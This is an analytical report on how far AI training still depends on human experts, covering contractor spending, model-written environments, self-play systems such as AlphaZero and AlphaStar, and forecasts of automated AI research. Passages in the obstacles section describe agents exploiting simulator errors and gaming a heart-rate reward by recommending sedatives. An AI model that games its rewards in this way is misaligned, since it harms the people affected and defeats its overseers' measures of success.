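Some of the work that laboratories buy from contractors may be done by AI. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories asked how a buyer can be sure that contractors aren't "just using LLMs". If some are, spending on experts overstates how much training depends on human experts.

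### What developers spend

Estimates of the whole market are rough. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue puts spending with outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year. Slator's *Data-for-AI Report* estimates $9.3 billion for 2026, but that figure includes licensed datasets and software platforms. Neither total includes work inside the laboratories.

Company accounts give a partial check. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs for 2025 totalled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing power for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else, so Anthropic must have spent less than that on outside data.

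Mercor's revenue shows how fast demand for expert labour has grown. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

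Developers also use their own computing power to generate data. *Transformer* cites guesses that this takes about 20% of their compute. For OpenAI, 20% of the projected 2026 budget for research and development (R&D) compute, which is about $19 billion, would be $3.8 billion. There is little evidence to test the guess. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs took 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three companies. The rest included synthetic data and experiments, which they could not separate.

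Forecasts of future spending differ even more. Slator expects spending to grow 18% a year, to about $21.5 billion in 2031. willdepue expects laboratories to spend over $100 billion a year by 2030, because much of the knowledge that models lack was never published. If OpenAI's research budget, which roughly doubled in 2026, is typical, data spending would fall far behind compute spending at Slator's growth rate, but could grow at a similar rate to it under willdepue's forecast.

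### Environments written by models

Researchers have started to automate the work that these companies sell. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,000 environments covering activities such as shopping, travel and finance. Each has a database, and generated code compares the database before and after the model acts. If the task was to cancel one order, for example, the code can check that this order has gone and the others remain. A language model helps judge the result. When generated code fails to run, the system sends the error message back to the model that wrote the code, and that model tries again.

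Other systems automate different parts of the work. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports 191 generated environments with about 7,000 scenarios, which its researchers used to train Qwen3 models. For programming tasks, a survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes a method in which one AI agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In *SPADE* (2026), the model that designs environments trains alongside the model that learns in them.

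These automated systems can already produce tasks at the scale used in training. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But people found the problems in those tasks and wrote the solutions and tests. *Agent-World* (2026) also relies on existing human work, since it builds environments from descriptions of real online tools. A developer that uses such methods buys fewer hours of expert work but still does not meet the test for training without human tasks.

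The quality of training environments is harder to establish than their quantity. Running the code shows that an environment works, but not that its tasks resemble real jobs or that a high score means success. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many model-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Some tasks can be checked automatically, such as by looking in a database to see whether an order was cancelled, but a check like that can't show whether a contract protects the client. Developers use rubrics for such work. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most of these rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models do it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that models will be able to write tests, rubrics and environments for AI research itself, where developers can watch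 closely for mistakes.

The leading laboratories don't publish what share of their training tasks was written by models, or how much those tasks improve a model compared with tasks written by experts. Outsiders therefore have to use what the laboratories buy to estimate how much they still depend on experts.

### Converting spending into hours

Total spending can rise because training needs more human work or because developers have more money. Hours of expert work per task are more informative, and can be roughly estimated from task prices. *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), from the Ukrainian finance site Мінфін, reports that experts earn up to $100 an hour. If two thirds of a $1,000 task goes to experts at that rate, it pays for about 6.7 hours of work. The usual price range of $200 to $2,000 per task gives 1.3 to 13 hours. Many experts earn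 less than $100 an hour, so the true figures are probably higher.

The same method gives total hours. Мінфін reports that Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day, enough for at least 15,000 hours at $100 an hour. Two thirds of its June revenue rate would be about $3.7 million a day, or 37,000 hours. If pay had not changed, Mercor's experts were working more than twice as many hours by the summer. Mercor may have taken some of that work from competitors, and the growth doesn't show whether each task needed more work.

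The next table describes one developer. Its figures are invented, except for the rate of pay, the experts' share of the price and Mechanize's estimate of compute per task. In the third year, models draft the tasks and experts only correct them, which lowers the price from $1,000 to $250.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tasks | $50 million | $100 million |
| Number of tasks | 50,000 | 400,000 |
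| Expert hours | 333,000 | 667,000 |
| Hours per task | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Compute for training on them | $120 million | $960 million |
| Hours per $1,000 of compute | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Each task needs only a quarter as much human work, even though spending and total hours both double. If the tasks are as good as before, the developer has moved closer to the milestone, although a supplier could present the doubled totals as growing dependence on experts.

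Hours of human work per task are a safer measure than hours per dollar of compute, because developers can spend more compute on each task without replacing any human work. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that the 140,000 tasks used to train MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, would have cost $14 million at an assumed $100 each. That is 28 times the $500,000 cost of the compute. The compute came to less than $4 per task, compared with Mechanize's figure of $2,400. By Mechanize's figure, a $2,000 task costs less than the compute spent on it, although people may have done far more work on it than on a $100 task.

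Hours per task can also be misleading if the tasks get longer. Making a bookkeeping task that takes an expert one hour might take seven hours, and making an audit task that takes an expert ten hours might take twenty. The work per task has nearly tripled, but the work for each hour of the expert's time has fallen from seven hours to two. A fair comparison therefore divides the time needed to make a task by the time an expert would need to do it, and compares tasks in the same field.

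### Why spending will fall late

Developers may keep paying experts long after models can write tasks that are nearly as good. Suppose an expert's task costs $1,000, a model's costs nothing, and training on either takes $2,400 of compute. Using the expert's task costs $3,400 in total, so it is the better purchase unless the model's task provides at least 71% of the benefit (2,400 / 3,400). For a $200 task, the threshold is 92%. The maths questions R-Zero generated for itself achieved about that share of the gain. If developers used ten times as much compute on each task, the threshold for the $1,000 task would rise to 96%.

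Continued spending is therefore weak evidence that developers still need experts, and spending would probably fall only some time after they stopped needing them. In November 2026 spending still seemed to be rising. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Mercor sells such knowledge, and he was announcing $750 million of new investment in the company. He also wrote that its network has over five million experts, but that figure doesn't show how many hours they work. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants to sell to Chinese developers.

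### What would signal that the milestone is near

The clearest early sign would be a steady fall in expert hours per task, adjusted for task length, in fields such as law and medicine where no program can check the work. The fall would count only if the models kept improving at the usual rate, since a developer can always save hours by accepting worse tasks. A fall only in programming tasks would mean less, because developers can reuse so much existing human work in that field.

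Later, laboratories should start to buy less expert work in total, and the rest should shift from training tasks to final exams, which the milestone allows people to write and mark. This change might not show in Mercor's total revenue, because the company is selling more to other businesses and expects to get less than a third of its revenue from foundation model developers by 2030. Supplier revenue could also fall for unrelated reasons. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, which would move the work in-house without reducing it.

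The strongest evidence would still come from comparing two copies of a model, one trained on tasks written by experts and the other on tasks written by models. If the second copy did about as well as the first on independent exams in law and medicine, the milestone would be close, even if the laboratory were still spending billions on experts.

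## Judging systems that learn from scratch

Nearly all the models in the self-play experiments had already been trained on human text, so game-playing programs are better evidence on learning from scratch. Several matched or surpassed the best human players without training on any human games. A forecaster estimating when AI systems could learn from scratch has to judge how far that success would extend beyond games.

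### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any Go position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. Its parameters start out random, so at first both are useless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program improves by repeating three steps:

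1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play a little further ahead. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The program plays a whole game against itself, favouring the moves that the search tried most often. The rules then determine who won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the results.

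During a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have the same Q. The first has a P of 0.6 and the search has tried it five times, so P / (1 + N) is 0.1. The second has a P of 0.2 and the search hasn't tried it, so P / (1 + N) is 0.2 and the search picks it next.

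Apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, the training penalty is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The second part works like the penalty in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of the human writer's words. If the network gave a move 40% and the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the 40% towards 75%. The network is always imitating a somewhat stronger player, which is itself with time to look ahead. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

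AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with 800 simulations per move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each game. The table gives each version's training and the result of its 100-game match.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Match result |
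|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

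AlphaGo Lee had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on rules and weights that human experts had refined. The training times were short largely because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one chip.

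Training on human games helped little in Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human players. It started out ahead and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from people. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

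### Why it worked in board games

The method relies on an exact simulator. To look ahead, the program must compute the position that follows each move, which the rules of Go determine exactly. This search raised the larger AlphaGo Zero network's Elo rating from 3,055, when it played its first choice without looking ahead, to 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

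The rules of a board game also decide the result, so even two players moving at random produce a correct training signal. Computers can also play many games quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during training, about 1,360 a second. A person playing one game an hour nonstop would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

Silver and colleagues report that people also supplied AlphaZero with the rules, a network design suited to a grid, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game. None of these shows which moves are good, so AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero, falls short only on breadth.

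In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems, such as protein folding". AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins, but it needed laboratory measurements because there is no set of rules that a program could use to score its own guesses about proteins.

### Harder video games

StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units, has the same three advantages as Go: it runs on a computer, somebody wins, and a developer can run many copies at once. Yet DeepMind first trained its AlphaStar system to predict the actions in recorded human matches, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepMind penalised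 it for straying too far from the human-trained version and sometimes rewarded it for following human strategies. After 44 days it ranked above 99.8% of players.

According to DeepMind, self-play alone wasn't enough to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground troops. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to carry out thousands of correct steps by chance. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. AlphaStar therefore trained against a league of almost 900 past and present players.

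In a smaller experiment on one map, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540. A version without data from human games reached only 149, below the 418 scored by the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. An exact simulator, a clear score and easy repetition are therefore not always enough for a system to learn from scratch. It must also be able to get from bad play to good play through small steps that each improve its results.

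OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, did learn without human games, contrary to the LessWrong reviewer's claim. OpenAI (2018) reported that its agents "start with random parameters" and do not use human replays. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the agents trained by self-play, with 80% of games against the current version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games.

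OpenAI's developers made learning easier in other ways. They based the reward partly on statistics that players follow during a game, such as wealth and kills, so that an agent received feedback on its progress long before it won. They also wrote scripts to choose each hero's items and limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. Because the scripts contain human strategy, OpenAI Five would not meet a strict standard for learning from scratch, even as a specialist.

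The detailed reward may have been helpful rather than necessary. In a simpler one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI tried rewarding only wins and losses. The agent learned about ten times more slowly but still reached the level of semi-professional players. A similar slowdown in the full game would have required much more computation. Training the full system, which could only play Dota 2, already took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. That is more than a fifth of what GPT-3 needed.

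Dreamer comes closest to a general method. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practises inside its own predictions. It therefore doesn't need the rules in advance, although it still needs a game to learn from. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, reports that the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks. Dreamer was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch. A player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and smelt the iron before they can mine a diamond. The researchers rewarded twelve items along the way, so people had again chosen the intermediate steps.

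The next version, Dreamer 4, went back to using human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it obtained diamonds without interacting with the game during training, but its world model learned from recordings of people playing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that has since added newer systems, puts the recordings at 2,500 hours. Dreamer 4 also learned to copy the players' actions before it began to practise in its world model's predictions.

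| System | Recorded human play | Other help from people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | Exact rules for looking ahead |
| AlphaStar | Before and during reinforcement learning | Rewards for following human strategies |
| OpenAI Five | None | Detailed reward, scripted purchases, fewer heroes |
| Dreamer | None | Rewards for steps towards the diamond |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | Rewards specific to Minecraft |

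Human games barely helped in Go and made an enormous difference in StarCraft. That should make a forecaster cautious about treating Go as typical.

### The case for learning from experience everywhere

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that these methods can work outside games. Their agents would learn from one long stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's chatbots mostly handle short, separate conversations. They would act in the world through sensors, software and machines. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam marks or the strength of a material, and they would plan by predicting how their actions would affect those measurements. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* summarises their forecast that experience will become the main source of improvement,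 and that there will be far more of it than the human data used to train current systems.

They reason that a system that imitates people has trouble discovering what people don't know. Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The comparison implies that the shortcut worked, but doesn't settle whether a developer should use it first and switch to experience later, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. Much of the paper's argument would hold for a system that began with human text, so a forecaster can agree with it without predicting an early date for learning from scratch.

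Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has made the more radical bet. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) traces its history through company records. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, set it up in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June it chose Google to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar.

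The company works in secret, so outsiders can judge only its funding and hires. These show that experienced researchers and investors consider the idea worth a large gamble. They are weak evidence of when it might succeed, because investors can profit from backing a small chance of an enormous success. The company may also use the money to build something useful that falls well short of the milestone, such as an agent that controls factories.

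Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a podcast interview, gives their target as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts. A human brain uses about that much power, while a single data-centre AI chip can draw around 1,000 watts. The target has no date. It also doesn't specify which tasks the machine should be able to do, so Oak Lab could reach it without coming near broad competence.

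Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction. On this view, a learner trained on a simulator's output picks up the simulator's simplifications and cannot detect them. Ineffable's investors Huang and Lin describe an agent learning in a specially built world. If Sutton and Javed are right, such an agent would have to leave that world to become broadly competent. Otherwise, a good enough simulator could make the milestone much easier to reach.

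### What stands in the way

The rules of Go fit on a page, while those of Dota 2 take hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Nobody has comparable code for a human body or an economy. Engineers have good simulators for narrow purposes, such as calculating the load on a bridge or the airflow over a wing, but systems trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit any error in them. A system might design a bridge that stands in simulation only because the simulator leaves out rust. It could instead learn its own world model, as Dreamer does, but it would need real measurements to learn from.

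Those measurements take time. If a system learned biology from day-long experiments in a laboratory that ran 1,000 at once, it would need 120 years to complete 44 million, the number of chess games AlphaZero played. Studying each result repeatedly would hardly reduce the number of experiments needed, at least with OpenAI Five's method. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent competent play. Methods that learn a world model reuse experience much better, so in fields where experiments are slow, improving sample efficiency would bring the milestone closer than faster chips would.

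Rewards are another difficulty. An agent that earns points for lowering a patient's heart rate could score well by recommending sedatives. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward, such as by reporting that they feel worse. The milestone allows such reports of results, but not ratings of an agent's plans.

Most fields also lack the evenly matched opponent that self-play provides in games. Even in mathematics, AlphaProof relied on problems derived from human ones, because the rules of logic don't determine which statements are worth proving. A system that taught itself medicine or engineering would need another source of problems that grow harder as it improves.

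Supporters of learning from scratch often point to animals, which learn from experience without reading anything. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to Sutton's version of this argument in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). A newborn zebra can run within an hour of birth. If it started with random movements, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does, it would not survive long enough to learn. Most of its ability to run comes from evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining on human text as a crude substitute for evolution.

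The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that a machine needs human text. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is 0.2% of the size of GPT-3. That is too small to hold much detailed knowledge of the world, so evolution must have passed on mostly a good way of learning, along with some reflexes and drives. The milestone lets researchers supply the learning method, but they would still have to find one that good. The amount of computation used in evolution's search gives a very rough idea of how hard that could be.

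### A rough ceiling from evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at an average moment, most of them in tiny worms, together performed about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, that is on the order of 10⁴¹ operations.

If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, the wait is

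ln(10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶)) / ln(5) = 32.9 / 1.61 ≈ 20 years

which leads to about 2045. Researchers also find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If they cut the requirement to a third every year, the effective growth is fifteenfold, and the wait falls to 32.9 / 2.71, or about 12 years. The second row of the table assumes that growth in computing power slows in 2030, as Epoch AI expects. The doubling rate is only an illustration.

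| Growth of the largest run | Computing power alone | With efficiency tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout | 20 years | 12 years |
| Fivefold until 2030, then doubling | 41 years | 16 years |

These figures are not forecasts. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and its only feedback was which animals left offspring. A training algorithm gets far more information from each attempt, so the real requirement could be many orders of magnitude lower. Cotra also estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. Grok 4's training used 500 times as many, so someone who knew the right learning method might already have enough computing power.

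The estimate could also be too low, so it is a loose upper bound at best. It counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment, which a developer would also have to simulate. Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth, in which case repeating it could take more computation. The efficiency gains come mostly from models trained on human text, and nobody knows whether they would carry over to systems trained without it. At today's prices, 10⁴¹ operations would cost around 10²³ dollars, about a billion times the yearly output of the world economy. The 20-year figure assumes that cheaper chips and bigger budgets will close that gap in time, and that somebody will then use the largest training run in history for a system that learns without human text.

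The calculation is still useful for checking other people's claims. A forecaster who is certain that learning from scratch is centuries away has to explain why computing power or efficiency will stop improving. One who expects it within a few years is assuming that researchers will find a method that needs far less computation than evolution's search, and should be able to say what that method might be.

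### Results that would count as progress

A StarCraft agent that reached grandmaster level without human replays, scripted choices or rewards for intermediate steps would be more informative than another superhuman board-game player. AlphaZero already showed in 2017 that a system can master board games without human examples. The StarCraft agent would show that a system can overcome on its own the obstacle that led AlphaStar's developers to train it on human games. Several of those developers, who know what went wrong, now work at Ineffable.

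Breadth would matter more. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* leaves learning a single world model across many domains to future research. If one network learned many environments in turn, kept its earlier skills and learned each new environment faster than an untrained network could, it would be accumulating knowledge as a general learner must. An examiner should choose the new environments, because a developer could pick ones that closely resemble the earlier ones.

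A system would also have to discover something that its designers hadn't built into its world. For example, it might practise chemistry in a simulator and then, after a few hundred real laboratory experiments instead of millions, correctly predict reactions that the simulator gets wrong. That would answer the objections about both missing simulators and slow trials.

The most useful evidence for dating the milestone would be measurements of how systems that learn from scratch improve with more computing power. Developers can forecast this improvement for language models because they have measured it over many sizes. If somebody trained broad systems from scratch at five or six scales and their scores on practical problems rose steadily, a forecaster could extend the trend to the level of a text-trained model and estimate the computing power needed. Until such measurements exist, any precise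 date for learning from scratch depends mainly on the forecaster's judgement.

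## Estimating how far automated AI research would shorten the wait

If AI systems took over most AI research, methods that need less human material might arrive much sooner than they would at the past rate of progress. But models learn to do research largely from human material, so a shortage of it could also delay the automation of research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighed the two effects in its September 2026 essay.

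### From automated research to less data

The essay concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the supply of computing power stays roughly constant. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become as productive at AI research as the people who now do it.
2. They design a learning method with much better sample efficiency.
3. The new method also works in fields that had no part in its development.
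4. AI systems then learn each job from about as many examples as a person needs, or fewer, and companies can collect those within months.

Forethought dates the start of the explosion from parity, the point at which a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its people. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay parity. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few records of how researchers decide which experiment to run. If skills gained through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

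For the second step, Forethought's main argument is that people prove better sample efficiency is possible. It estimates that language models learn from between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. It concedes that nobody is sure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far, so it has no measured trend to extend. It lists several possible routes to better efficiency and predicts that some combination of them will work. One is in-context learning, where a model picks up a skill from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

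The third step separates trained models from the methods that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network for either game. Today's language models use a network design called the Transformer, which researchers developed for text but which also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to understand string theory. Developers could also test whether methods transfer, by developing them on programming and maths, trying them on accounting software and online games, and keeping only those that work on both sets of tasks.

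These examples are all methods that transferred well, and people tend to forget the ones that didn't. DeepMind's Dreamer supports Forethought's view, since it worked on a wide range of tasks with the same settings. But self-play alone wasn't enough for StarCraft II. Learning methods seem to transfer better than trained models, but a method can still fail in a field where early attempts almost never succeed.

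For the last step, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras, which would yield over 300 years of experience in four months. Companies might refuse to share such data. In one of the essay's examples, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If one holds out, profits rise to $5, of which the holdout takes $4. Each firm has a reason to hold out because $4 is more than an equal share of the $9. An AI company could instead train a separate model for each firm's exclusive use, but the AI would then learn more slowly. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

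Recordings of people at work are human demonstrations, even if a system needs only a few of them. Even if every step of the argument is right, AI could transform the economy while still needing human tasks or answers for its training.

### What could run short

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage, which matter at different times.

| Shortage | What is missing | Before parity | During the explosion |
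|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind developers already have | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Little effect, because better methods need less data |
| Quality | Better examples of skills already in the data | Already reduces those gains | Progress slows once data must surpass the best human work |
| Coverage | Examples of skills absent from the data | May delay automation of AI research | Progress slows when AI invents techniques that no person has written about |

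The quality problem arises because developers now improve their data largely by having people demonstrate skills they already have. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI models surpass the best bankers, no expert can demonstrate the next improvement. Developers would then depend on answers that AI models reach with extra computation, and on problems that experts can check but not solve. Data quality can therefore keep rising beyond the level of human experts, but each improvement costs developers more.

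Forethought calls the coverage problem a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such collection would exist, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough because models need many varied examples to master an idea. AI systems doing research might therefore fall behind people on techniques the systems had invented, even if they matched people on older ones. They could generate the missing examples themselves, but that would take computing power. The problem would disappear once models learned new ideas as efficiently as people do.

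A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until models have roughly human sample efficiency, because good research judgement on a moving frontier has to come from few examples. A footnote in the essay gives a partial answer: at parity, people would still do the parts of the work with the least data, and AI systems working alone would manage through constant checking and testing. If the reader is right, research still led by people has to improve sample efficiency first, and automated research would do little to bring that improvement forward.

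### Whether the handicap stays constant

Forethought concludes that these shortages would slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration, because no step above the human ceiling can draw on human expertise and so every step is harder by about the same amount. The author would be surprised if the shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long.

Suppose three successive improvements, each taking two thirds as long as the one before, would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without any shortage. The table shows how different handicaps change these times. The last column gives the total time for these and all later improvements, assuming the pattern continues.

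| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 36 |
| 1.5 times at every step | 18 | 12 | 8 | 54 |
| Multiplies by 1.2 at every step | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 72 |
| Multiplies by 1.5 at every step | 18 | 18 | 18 | No limit |

The claim about a constant handicap is arithmetically correct. Progress still accelerates if the handicap grows slowly, but growth of 20% a step doubles the total time, which is the most the author finds plausible. At 50% a step, progress no longer accelerates. In general, progress accelerates only if r × h is less than 1, where r is the length of each step relative to the one before and h is the factor by which the handicap grows at each step.

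Forethought argues for a constant handicap but has no direct measurement of it. It notes that data in many fields have already been approaching the human ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which it finds plausible, the effect is probably small. It also considers the possibility that quality gets gradually harder to improve as data approach the ceiling. Past trends would then already include the slowdown, and progress would speed up once data passed the ceiling. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because drawing out existing expertise seems a different kind of work from constructing better data.

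The self-play experiments offer some evidence for both cases. In R-Zero, the voted answers became less accurate as the questions got harder, so the handicap grew. AlphaProof avoided this problem by using a proof checker. AI research falls between the two. A program can quickly measure whether a new training method lowers a small model's prediction error, but it can't determine whether the method will work in a model a thousand times larger, or which line of research will produce useful results in two years.

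A handicap can also grow because AI speeds up only some parts of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process takes half the computing power, making one of them need a tenth as much cuts the total by 45%. Another tenfold improvement cuts it by only 4.5% of the original total. Progress therefore speeds up and then slows again unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

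A constant handicap therefore seems reasonable for the parts of AI research that software can measure easily. For research judgement and for fields without automated checkers, the evidence favours a growing handicap, though nobody has measured how fast it grows.

### The sceptics' case

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer before the essay appeared that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion from the outset. AI research depends on many skills that people learn on the job and seldom write down, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and making chips. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. He thinks these delays would add several years to the process.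 He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms, which Forethought's second step may require.

Forethought's essay accepts part of Reed's objection, that data may delay the automation of AI research. But a software explosion doesn't require AI systems to make chips, so some of the knowledge Reed lists could stay with people. Developers also employ the relevant experts and can watch where their models fail. The objection is strongest for research judgement, which AI systems would need from the start.

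The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field, meaning step-by-step records of experts at work. Sceptics also see a circular problem, because models can't simulate a messy workplace until they have learned from data about it. Forethought replies that this is true of today's learning methods, but that automated research would replace them. Developers' spending on experts supports Patel's description of current methods, but it can't show whether a better method will appear.

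The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers of self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. Supporters of a fast intelligence explosion, such as Forethought's Tom Davidson, answer that people learn from far less data. A teenager can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice. That figure leaves out some 16 years of watching how people and objects move, although a machine could learn much of that from video.

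Better sample efficiency also wouldn't remove the need for testing. Suppose regulators require a self-driving car to cause fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that the car meets the standard, testers need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident, however quickly it learned to drive. Testing like this delays the date when AI can do a job safely more than the date when it learns to do the job.

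### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic rates its own research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes work done under close human direction, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

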